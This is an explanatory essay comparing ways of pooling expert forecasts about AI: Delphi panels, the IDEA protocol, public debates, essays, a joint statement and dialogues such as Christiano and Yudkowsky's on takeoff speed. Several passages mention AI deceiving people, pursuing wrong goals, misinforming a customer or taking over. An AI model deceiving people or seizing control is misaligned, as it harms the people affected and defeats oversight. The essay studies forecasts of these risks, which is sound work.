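Panelists can also agree on a number for incompatible reasons. One forecaster may say 2035 because she expects rapid research and slow regulators, and another because he expects slow research and regulators who don't care. A Delphi panel would record a consensus, but news of a research breakthrough should change his date a great deal and hers very little. Speed and Metwally call a result a strong consensus only if at least 75% of a panel agree and clearly share their justifications. They add a category called conditional consensus for experts who give different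 ratings but name the same conditions under which each rating would be right. They tested this method with panels of six senior experts on health and sports training, not on forecasts. In the accounts example, it would have replaced the dispute with a single conditional forecast of the early 2030s if the law changes and much later if it doesn't.

### What Delphi studies of AI have asked

Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues that found only 13 Delphi studies of AI futures from 2014 to 2024. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report in *Governing rapid technological change* that most Delphi work on AI concerns its use in particular fields, such as healthcare, education and manufacturing. Those studies may be useful to a hospital planner, but they provide little evidence about when AI research will run without people.

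Saeri, Graham and colleagues published a much bigger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The questions covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

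For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies continued as now and once assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the answers and the full anonymous comments, along with summaries. This is more feedback than Delphi panels usually receive. The survey software also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged.

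On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, under business as usual. With pragmatic efforts, the figure fell to 12%. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The range of about 17% to 26% around the 21.5% describes the uncertainty in the panel's average. Individual experts were much further apart, and Saeri and colleagues report that the sharpest disagreement was about the chance of the worst outcomes. The researchers did not apply a consensus rule to these estimates.

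They did apply a consensus rule to a different set of questions, about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Members answered on a five-point scale, and the panel counted as reaching consensus on an item if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Some of that difference comes from the rule. If the median is five out of five, at least half the panel chose five, which is close to the required 60%, whereas a median of three can occur even if hardly anyone chose three.

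Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the panel's probabilities for separate risks as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap and nobody asked the experts for an overall figure. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Asking for an overall figure would have been useful. An expert who gave 10% to each risk and 30% to the whole list would have had to explain how the risks were connected, and one who thought 85% was too high might have lowered some of her answers.

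Many members also volunteered or joined on a colleague's recommendation, and people who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The forecasts will also be hard to score in 2030. Deaths and financial losses can be added up but are hard to attribute to AI, and the definition of catastrophe also includes civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms, which is harder to measure. Saeri and colleagues conclude that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" some disagreements, and suggest adversarial collaboration for those.

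### Turoff's Policy Delphi

By 1970, Murray Turoff had proposed a version of Delphi called the Policy Delphi for questions that have no single correct answer, such as what a government ought to do. Its organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree, ask them to rate each option, and use the later rounds to bring out the assumptions behind their differences rather than to reach consensus.

Ojanen and colleagues ran a Delphi panel on European AI regulation in 2024. They invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, for a total of 29 different people. Participants rated statements on two five-point scales, one for how probable they were and one for how desirable. One statement was that the EU would set up new ways for citizens to take part in governing AI, such as citizen panels.

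Panel members thought the policies they most wanted, including greater citizen participation, were less likely to happen. Organisers of AI forecasts could also ask experts with a stake in the answer what they expect and, separately, what they would like. Readers could then at least look for a pattern between the two answers, though one wouldn't prove bias, since people can want something for the same reasons that they expect it.

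Unusually for a Delphi, the organisers didn't give members the detailed first-round results or ask them to revise their answers, and only 12 of the 19 people in the second round had taken part in the first. New members brought in more views, as intended, but the results can't show whether any argument changed anyone's mind. The panel is also a poor guide to what AI companies think, because it had two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second.

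### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the numerical estimates of a Delphi panel and adds a discussion. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate. The experts then meet to compare estimates and reasons. Afterwards each makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the organisers combine the results. Meeting makes the process less anonymous, but it lets experts ask one another what a reason means, which they cannot do in a questionnaire.

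SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has used the protocol to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. After a trial that linked one test of AI ability to one part of the risk, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. The panel considered ransomware attacks by moderately capable groups on small and medium-sized companies, and estimated quantities such as the number of groups, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage done. The researchers also tried using language models in the role of experts.

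These were conditional forecasts. For each part of the risk, the experts considered five levels of AI ability, each represented by the hardest task that an AI could complete on a standard hacking test. Ten parts at five levels made 50 estimates, and for each the protocol required four numbers:

- a best guess;
- the lowest plausible value;
- the highest plausible value;
- the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two.

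People asked directly for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. IDEA is meant to reduce this overconfidence by having each expert pick her own limits first and then say how sure she is of them. The method is also a lot of work, with each person giving about 200 numbers and 50 written reasons per round. Murray and colleagues say the process takes skilled people weeks or months, which may help explain why 34 of the 43 didn't take part. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's companion paper, also mentions expert fatigue as a problem.

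The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their estimates of quantities also moved further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Forecasters would most like guidance on the more capable AIs, but it's hard to see how another round could have provided it, since nobody had yet seen criminals use an AI that good.

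Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation between the two, calculated for each expert, ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert near 0.08 was about as sure of her estimate when she disagreed with the group as when she agreed with it, which could reflect either overconfidence or knowledge the others lacked. Some estimates also appeared to be mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for attackers without AI, seemingly because they had overlooked the baseline.

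To combine the estimates, the team ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew every value from that person's answers, so outliers stayed in the result. For this panel, the average total risk lay above the middle half of the simulated outcomes because a minority of very high values pulled it up. Applied to the five forecasters and their accounts department, the same procedure would show a four-in-five chance of an early date and a one-in-five chance of 2060, whereas the median showed only 2032.

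## Public debates and joint statements

In a public debate, two sides argue for opposite answers to one question, usually worded as a motion. Speakers talk for a few minutes at a time, and the audience judges. A dissenter makes her own argument and an opponent has to answer it publicly, whereas in a Delphi panel the organisers decide how much of her argument the others get to read.

Many organisers poll the audience before and after a debate, and the side that gains votes wins. Vice's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* describes one such debate, part of an American series, on the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence". At the start, 30% of voters backed the motion, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. The reporter, who had written about future technology before, opposed the motion at first but supported it by the end.

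### Why a debate might find the best objections

The argument for debate is that it motivates both sides to search hard for flaws in each other's arguments. A debater who overlooks the weakest point in the other side's case may lose, whereas a panel member loses nothing by keeping a doubt to herself. But debaters look for objections that will persuade the audience, and these may not be the ones that would change a forecaster's mind.

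The argument also assumes that debaters know enough to find the strong objections. This is plausible when organisers invite people who have held their views for years, but less so when they assign the sides, as researchers have done in some experiments.

In a live debate, a bad objection should fail within minutes because the opponent can reply, but only if the format gives the opponent enough time to answer. A speaker needs ten seconds to point out that people have always feared new technology, and her opponent may need five minutes to explain why this case could be different.

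Finally, listeners have to prefer good arguments to confident ones. Suppose a speaker puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30% and admits that her opponent's last point might bring it down to 20%. That admission would be especially useful to anyone collecting forecasts, but many listeners would think she was backing down. A debater who expects that reaction has a good reason not to admit it.

### The Munk Debate

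On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal institute Mila in favour, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute against. According to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), each speaker had six minutes to open and a short turn for rebuttal, then the four talked freely for about 40 minutes and gave closing statements.

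Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it. The organisers' results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records this three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

A three-point difference is weak evidence. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email, and the number who did is not publicly known. Even a random sample of 500 audience members would have a margin of error of about four points, and the people who replied probably weren't a random sample.

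The scoring also favours whichever side starts behind. Suppose neither side was more persuasive and one listener in ten on each side switched. The supporters would lose 6.7 points, gain 3.3 and finish on 63.6%, almost exactly the actual result. Munk Debates (2023) reported the net change, 3%, as the share of the audience who had changed their opinions, whereas in this example 10% changed them.

Even with perfect ballots, the vote would measure only how many people in one hall came to accept or reject the motion. A listener who went from 95% sure to 55% sure would vote the same way both times. The vote also can't show which speaker persuaded those who switched, which matters because LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other. According to von Wendt, LeCun thought that superhuman AI was possible and that engineers would make it docile, while Mitchell thought it wasn't coming in the foreseeable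 future, so a vote against the motion could have reflected either view.

The motion specified neither a date nor a probability. Tegmark put the risk above 10%. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping humanity out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, and Mitchell declined to give a number. Two people who both estimated a 1% chance of extinction could vote differently if only one of them considered that large enough to be a threat. Tegmark and Bengio also argued that people had to take the danger seriously to prevent it. A listener could agree with them, and agree with LeCun that engineers would succeed in preventing it, and still not know how to vote.

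Even an attentive viewer could misreport the numbers. Von Wendt wrote that Bengio put the existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio replied in the comments that the figure was for superhuman AI arriving at all, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. According to another commenter, LeCun predicted that large language models would soon be obsolete. They still lead the field more than three years later, but LeCun can't be marked wrong because "soon" had no date.

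The same commenter had moved towards Bengio, while the audience in the hall moved the other way, because the other side had only made points he already knew and agreed with. This is only one case, but people plausibly don't change their minds on hearing an argument they have heard before. Von Wendt, who had hoped that Bengio and Tegmark would win and admitted his bias, thought that Mitchell and LeCun benefited from using familiar arguments, such as the claim that the media hype every problem.

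### Two essays in April 2025

The dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* allows a closer comparison of formats, because the same few people addressed it in essays, a debate, a written rebuttal and a joint article between April and November 2025.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. In early 2026 its AI makes its research on algorithms go 1.5 times as fast, and by January 2027 three times as fast. In March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research still goes only four times as fast, because coding was only one of the things slowing it down. Over the rest of 2027 the AI overtakes people at every task. The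 team thought this last stretch could plausibly go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

AI 2027 based its date for the superhuman coder mainly on METR's measure of the longest software tasks AI can complete. The length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since then. If the trend kept speeding up, AI would be able to complete tasks that take people years by March 2027. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play a crisis, comments from more than 100 people, and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting record. In a scenario published in 2021, he had correctly predicted $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports.

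Some of the scenario's intermediate steps can now be checked. METR's figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, and it would have to double more than nine times in ten months to reach even one working year of 2,000 hours by the following March. Progress on that measure is behind the scenario, but research speed is close to schedule. In the scenario, OpenBrain's research pace had doubled shortly before January 2027, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was also roughly double.

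When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later, as is normal when a few scenarios take much longer than the rest. Many readers nonetheless took the title as the forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He said a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to discuss. When they began writing, the scenario's pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median.

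Twelve days later, Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which was not written as a reply. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. It presents its thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large effects, spread over decades.

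Their forecast is based on the number of steps between an invention and its effects. In slides for a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan used software as an example. Researchers build a language model, a company turns it into a code editor, individuals start making simple apps with it, and eventually the industry might reorganise itself around software made for a single customer. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods, because organisations avoid complicated models that might fail unexpectedly. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in tests but then missed two thirds of cases. They also noted that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for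 at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor added that AI can't learn everything from computation. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious practice on real roads, whereas a chess program can play itself millions of times in a day. They also thought that people in some fields were already close to the best anyone could do, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post, argues that both predictions have failed or soon will. The Hindustan Times has reported that AI now beats some of the best individual forecasters, but this doesn't settle the forecasting prediction, which was mainly about teams with simple tools.

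### Seventy minutes of argument

Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated on a podcast that Bankless published on 4 June 2025 as *AI Debate* (2025). The two hosts prepared seven topics and held no vote. Kokotajlo soon asked whether he could question Narayanan himself.

Asked how the world would start to diverge from *AI 2027*, Narayanan wouldn't pick a single path but said that 2027 would look more or less like 2025. Kokotajlo agreed. In his scenario, AI companies make rapid progress internally in 2027, but the economy outside barely changes until the transformation starts in 2028. It became clear within a few minutes that the state of the economy in 2027 would not test one view against the other, though readers of the two essays could easily have thought it would. Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagreed about how fast the economy would change once superintelligence existed. Kokotajlo expected it to be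 fully automated in about a year, and Narayanan expected change to take decades.

Narayanan also doubted that superintelligence would arrive at all. He said computers became far better than people at chess because the limit there is calculation, but most tasks are more like writing, where the limits are knowledge of the world, disagreement about what counts as good, and how persuasive any text can be. Kokotajlo replied that by superintelligence he meant AI that was better than the best humans at every important cognitive task, even if only slightly, so a low ceiling on writing wouldn't rule it out.

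Narayanan then asked why being slightly better would speed anything up dramatically. This was a strong objection, because Kokotajlo's one-year figure depended on a large speed-up. For AI research, Kokotajlo said, his team had asked researchers at AI companies how much slower they would go with less computing power. They then imagined researchers working 30 times faster, each with a thirtieth of the usual computing power per unit of work. This and other methods gave a speed-up of about 25 times. The team hadn't done the same for other fields, so there he relied on the best performers. He reckoned that SpaceX makes progress around five times faster than Boeing, and that a superintelligence in charge might beat SpaceX by a similar margin. To estimate how fast a country could convert its factories, the team took the time this needed in the Second World War and divided it by three to five.

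Narayanan answered that if surgery takes up a tenth of a patient's hospital stay, an infinitely fast surgeon shortens the stay by only a tenth. Kokotajlo accepted that there were bottlenecks but argued that his comparison already included them, since SpaceX also has to test rockets and install machines. His reply is fair, but one admired company is weak evidence about a whole economy. Neither had a measurement that would have settled the disagreement.

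Narayanan and Kokotajlo also disagreed about politics. Narayanan argued that capability and power are separate, and that people can decline to give AI money, legal status or control of factories. He cited a Canadian decision that required Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. He said risks like that would force companies to develop ways of controlling AI before they used it for anything serious. Kokotajlo called this a crux. He thought companies were rightly cautious now, but that the government would side with the AI companies once they had superintelligence and could cite China as a reason.

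Kokotajlo then asked Narayanan to suppose that very powerful AI did arrive by the end of 2027. Narayanan said that he would have been "massively wrong" about timing, and that if control research hadn't sped up as well, "we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said that he would feel much more optimistic if superintelligence were 15 years away. Like the interviewer's test of an objection, this exchange showed that a good part of their disagreement about safety came from their disagreement about when powerful AI would arrive.

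Narayanan objected that *AI 2027* might help cause the race it warned about by persuading each country that the other was racing. Kokotajlo said this was his biggest worry about having published it, and that he wasn't entirely confident he had been right to do so. Admitting this would have been unwise for a debater trying to win a vote, but this conversation had no vote, and in that respect it was closer to a dialogue than to the Munk Debate.

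Live conversation also cleared up small misunderstandings quickly. Narayanan thought the scenario had AI speeding things up a millionfold. Kokotajlo told him the estimates never came close to that, and Narayanan apologised and moved on.

Asked about 2030, Narayanan expected severe disruption in some occupations but no large-scale replacement of jobs. Kokotajlo said that the world would "probably" be utterly transformed by then, with factories and mines that could keep growing without people. He had already shifted his own date towards 2028. Neither gave a probability, so although anyone can check in 2030 which forecast was closer, it will be hard to say how wrong the other was.

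### The written rebuttal

That summer Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten *AI 2027* to make it easier to read, replied to the Normal Technology essay on behalf of the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He quoted his opponents at length and argued against six of their claims one by one, which would have been hard to do on a podcast.

Alexander had a strong objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on slow adoption, which came from hospitals and courts buying prediction tools. These are among the most cautious customers, and he thought the boldest users would set the pace. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. His team's forecast depends on quick adoption only by AI companies,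 the government and the armed forces, so slow adoption by hospitals would not affect it much.

He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. He attributed the two decades that AI needed to learn to drive to how little it learned from each example, and he saw no reason to expect its learning efficiency to stay below the human level. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles suggested that learners might bring skills from evolution, in which case the comparison would tell us less about how efficiently people learn.

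Alexander complained that his opponents would not give a date for transformative AI. He could only guess that they meant something like 50 to 100 years, from their essay's comparison of the gap to the one between the industrial revolution and electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor had avoided such numbers because nobody has comparable past events or a precise model from which to derive a probability of AI catastrophe. Alexander answered that forecasters estimate the probability of nuclear war without either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. His point weakens the claim that AI risk is uniquely unsuited to probabilities, though the wide range also shows how imprecise such estimates are.

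### No halfway point

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They called Alexander's post a good-faith effort that mostly talked past them, and declined to answer it point by point because they would probably talk past him too. Alexander had taken self-improving AI to be the central disagreement and was surprised that they barely discussed it. They had left it out because they believe the real limits lie outside the AI, in laws, institutions and real-world data, and that a better AI design cannot remove them.

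They thought a middle ground between the two views was surprisingly hard to find. In their account, each view is a complete way of understanding how technology affects society, with its own assumptions and standards of evidence, so anyone who mixes the two risks contradicting themselves. They added that if they are wrong, they are therefore probably wrong altogether. They also objected to being treated as one end of a spectrum. They argued that comparing AI to electricity is hardly a sceptical position outside Silicon Valley, and suggested that theirs might already be the moderate view.

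A forecaster can consistently give a 40% chance that Kokotajlo's theory is right and a 60% chance that Narayanan's is, without blending the two. Her forecast will have one cluster of dates around 2030 and another many decades later, with little in between. If she has to report a single median, it may fall in a period that is unlikely under both theories, which is a reason to ask for the whole distribution.

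Narayanan and Kapoor declined to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045, which Kokotajlo's team considered a weakness of their framework. They replied that such scenarios make sense only to people who already think the way the team does, and that human choices leave very different futures open. They also wrote that no new breakthrough should make anyone doubt their view, because they expect slow effects however fast AI improves. This is consistent with their theory, but it means that AI solving a Millennium Problem doesn't count against them, so critics need evidence about how people use AI.

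The two sides also disagree about that evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor countered the figure for doctors with an American Medical Association survey in which a majority used AI, often for tasks like transcribing notes, but only 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Researchers could settle most of this disagreement with a better survey, without waiting until 2040.

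Narayanan and Kapoor said that they preferred moderated conversations to rebuttals and had held eight to ten such conversations in the past year. People understand each other more easily when they can interrupt, and they are more willing to ask stupid questions if the recording will be edited before release.

### Eleven points of agreement

A joint statement is a text that opponents draft together and all sign. In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, another of the *AI 2027* authors, went to a two-day workshop with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini to look for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a list of shared views, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

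The joint statement starts by defining "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would be a normal technology until roughly when strong AGI arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal at all. Several other points concern policy, such as outside audits of AI companies, whistleblower protection and keeping AI from controlling critical systems.

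Some of the forecasts are easier to score than others. All the signatories thought that most existing benchmarks would "saturate" within a few years, meaning that AI would match or beat experts. They also said it was possible for a single system to saturate every benchmark in the latest technical reports by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, which runs that test, verified a score of 100% by GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The model achieved that score with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% with the standard one. The signatories were right to take the possibility seriously, but their forecast could not have been wrong, because they said only that this was possible.

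They were just as guarded about everyday tasks. None of them would be "that surprised" if in late 2029 AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. One person might sign that sentence thinking the outcome 15% likely, and another thinking it 70% likely. Texts that several people must approve tend to use wording like this because it lets everyone agree.

The signatories made other, firmer forecasts. They said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with AI unable to discover new science independently. The forecast about science already looks doubtful. If mathematics counts as science and a model's 88 hours of work on a Millennium Problem counts as independent, the signatories were wrong more than two years before early 2029.

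Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave medians for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their medians in April, and they have revised them since. With these dates, they only barely agreed that strong AGI wouldn't arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but they wrote that they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This is the closest they came to giving a date in any of these exchanges. Alexander had written a long rebuttal without getting one from them.

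The table shows when the main points came up. Kapoor had also debated Kokotajlo and Lifland separately, so a few of these points may have come up first in those debates.

| Format | New objections | New predictions that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, April 2025 | None aimed at each other; Narayanan and Kapoor argue in general that adoption is slow and that people are near the limit in some fields | A superhuman coder in March 2027; AI no better than trained teams at geopolitical forecasting |
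| Live debate, June 2025 | The scenario may encourage a race; slightly better AI need not bring a huge speed-up; governments will side with AI companies | No large-scale job replacement by 2030 (Narayanan); a self-sustaining robot economy probably by 2030 (Kokotajlo) |
| Written rebuttal, summer 2025 | Bold users set the pace of adoption; AI may come to learn as much from each example as people do; opponents give no dates | Self-improving AI within two to ten years |
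| Newsletter reply, September 2025 | Adoption figures count trivial uses; the rebuttal attacks the wrong crux | None with a date |
| Joint article, November 2025 | Few, since the aim was agreement | Most benchmarks saturated within a few years; strong AGI probably not before 2029; people still better at many jobs for 50 years |

Most of the strong objections came from the debate and the rebuttal, and the joint article supplied more of the dates. The two sides agree about the near term, and if they expect much the same world until 2029, events before then will do little to show which of them is right.

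Narayanan and Kapoor named AI learning to improve itself as one development that could distinguish the two futures sooner. In a September footnote, repeated in the joint article, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong and that such self-improvement would make this more likely, but they didn't say how much more likely. One of the first readers to comment on the joint article asked both sides which observations in the next two or three years would change their minds the most. The signatories had promised only to keep working on measures that would distinguish the two futures.

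## Dialogues between forecasters who disagree

In a dialogue, all the participants have a view to defend and can question each other, whereas in an interview only the guest has a view to defend. Unlike a public debate, neither ends with one side winning.

### Questions, restatements and numbers

It helps to repeat the other person's view before objecting to it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy, began by summarising Narayanan's claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In his view, she said, developers have to wait for a travel-booking agent to fail in real use before it can learn from the failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Narayanan could then correct her summary before she argued with him. Critics of essays rarely get such corrections, so Alexander had to guess what date his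 opponents had in mind.

Follow-up questions also help clarify disagreements. A forecaster who says that AI will "hit bottlenecks" may mean a delay of two years or fifty. In a conversation, the other person can ask which, as a panel member reading a summary can't, and can also ask for a probability. Even a rough probability shows whether the two disagree by a little or a lot.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky, autumn 2021

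Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known researchers on AI risk, both thought AI might end in catastrophe, but they disagreed about what the years before it would look like. Christiano expected AI to improve quickly but smoothly, with huge investment and visible economic effects well before any system could take over. Yudkowsky thought the world might look fairly ordinary until AI crossed some threshold, after which events would move too fast for anyone to react.

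On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky typed his reactions to Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" as he read it, and the two then talked in a text chat. They continued a week later with Cotra. Yudkowsky suggested that he thought of AGI as an innovation, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, while Christiano thought of it as the performance of a whole industry. Christiano agreed, and added that innovations seldom have big effects at first because they start small and become more like industries as they grow.

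Cotra, acting as a go-between, asked Christiano and Yudkowsky how likely it was that AI would go from below human level to far above it in two hours, or in two years. She guessed that Christiano would say "no way" to two hours, and that Yudkowsky would say "who knows" to the whole range. Christiano confirmed her guess about him, because he thought an AI able to make the leap in two hours must come after one that needs two years. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but said they differed on whether it would come more than two years before the faster one.

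That sentence is much more precise than "smooth or sudden". If the slower AI arrives more than two years ahead, it finishes its leap before the faster one exists, and people see the change coming. If it arrives six months ahead, the faster AI overtakes it. Christiano's rough guess was that the time needed for the leap would halve each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so on that guess the slower AI would arrive about 13 years before the faster one.

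Christiano and Yudkowsky talked again in early November, and this time restating went badly at first. Yudkowsky said he couldn't work out a version of Christiano's model that was consistent with the software industry of the 1980s and 1990s, where small firms beat large ones. Christiano had mostly given up on explaining his model and wanted to make predictions instead.

They did better with an analogy about cheetahs. Yudkowsky pointed out that human intelligence was no use for outrunning a cheetah until people could build cars, so an investor in fast animals would have ignored humans until very late. Investors might ignore the path to AGI in the same way. Christiano rewrote the analogy one step at a time, and Yudkowsky agreed to each step until they reached the question of when AI would start replacing researchers, which had no counterpart in evolution. Christiano expected AI to speed up research,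 and to attract enormous investment for that reason, years before it could take over. To Yudkowsky, an AI that could replace human designers sounded as if the world was about to end or already had.

Five years later, METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of development at Anthropic. This fits Christiano's order of events, since the speed-up and the investment have both come before any takeover. It doesn't show that the interval will last for years, as he expected it to.

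### One question about Atari

The November conversation had started with a paper on EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind's earlier system, MuZero, had trained on 200 million frames, although it also played better. Yudkowsky thought the EfficientZero result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view", because it looked like a sudden jump in a field where a leading laboratory had worked hard.

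The writer Gwern then estimated that EfficientZero needed only about a quarter as many frames as MuZero for the same performance. Christiano replied that the field had probably improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so a fourfold gain from EfficientZero was not astonishing. Later that day he said the result did not come close to refuting his view. Yudkowsky didn't say whether he still thought it refuted Christiano's view.

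The next day Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had assumed that Yudkowsky was talking about a jump of ten times or more, asked whether a fourfold gain would also count against Christiano. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, because he too had first thought the jump was between ten and a hundred times. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years did not challenge Christiano's view at all.

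Later in November, Christiano listed what had happened since. The gain was in line with earlier progress, and DeepMind had published similar results and seemed not to have cared much about this measure. Yudkowsky answered, "I broadly agree; you win a Bayes point", meaning that events had fitted Christiano's predictions better than his own. They reached this agreement only after a third person asked one clear question, which would have been just as easy to ask on the first day.

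### The Olympiad forecasts

In their 2021 conversations, Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave a probability that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of hard problems for school pupils. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano wrote in February 2022, records both probabilities and what he would conclude from each result.

Yudkowsky's estimate was "at least 16%". Christiano's was initially below 4%, but he raised it to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem in one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and set a rule in advance for deciding which problem was hardest. Yudkowsky gave no estimate for that question.

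Christiano gave an AI gold medal an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 16%, so neither thought it likely. By Bayes' rule, a gold should double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If AI failed to win gold, the ratio would be 92% to 84% in Christiano's favor, and he would gain only about an eighth of a bit. A reader who had favored Christiano's view nine to one would favor it four and a half to one after a gold, and so would still put 82% on Christiano.

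On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet, and that the method wasn't specific to the task. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google also announced a gold, and both models solved the same five problems, just enough for the medal. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

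Christiano's Brier score was 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.71, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. A reader had opened a play-money market on the same question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and another reader mentioned betting it down from 58% to 40%, which he considered a very good bet. Even his 40% would have scored 0.36. Entrants in the 2022 persuasion tournament also underestimated the models. The dialogue produced a question on which the two men disagreed and that could later be scored, but a few people betting play money gave a better estimate.

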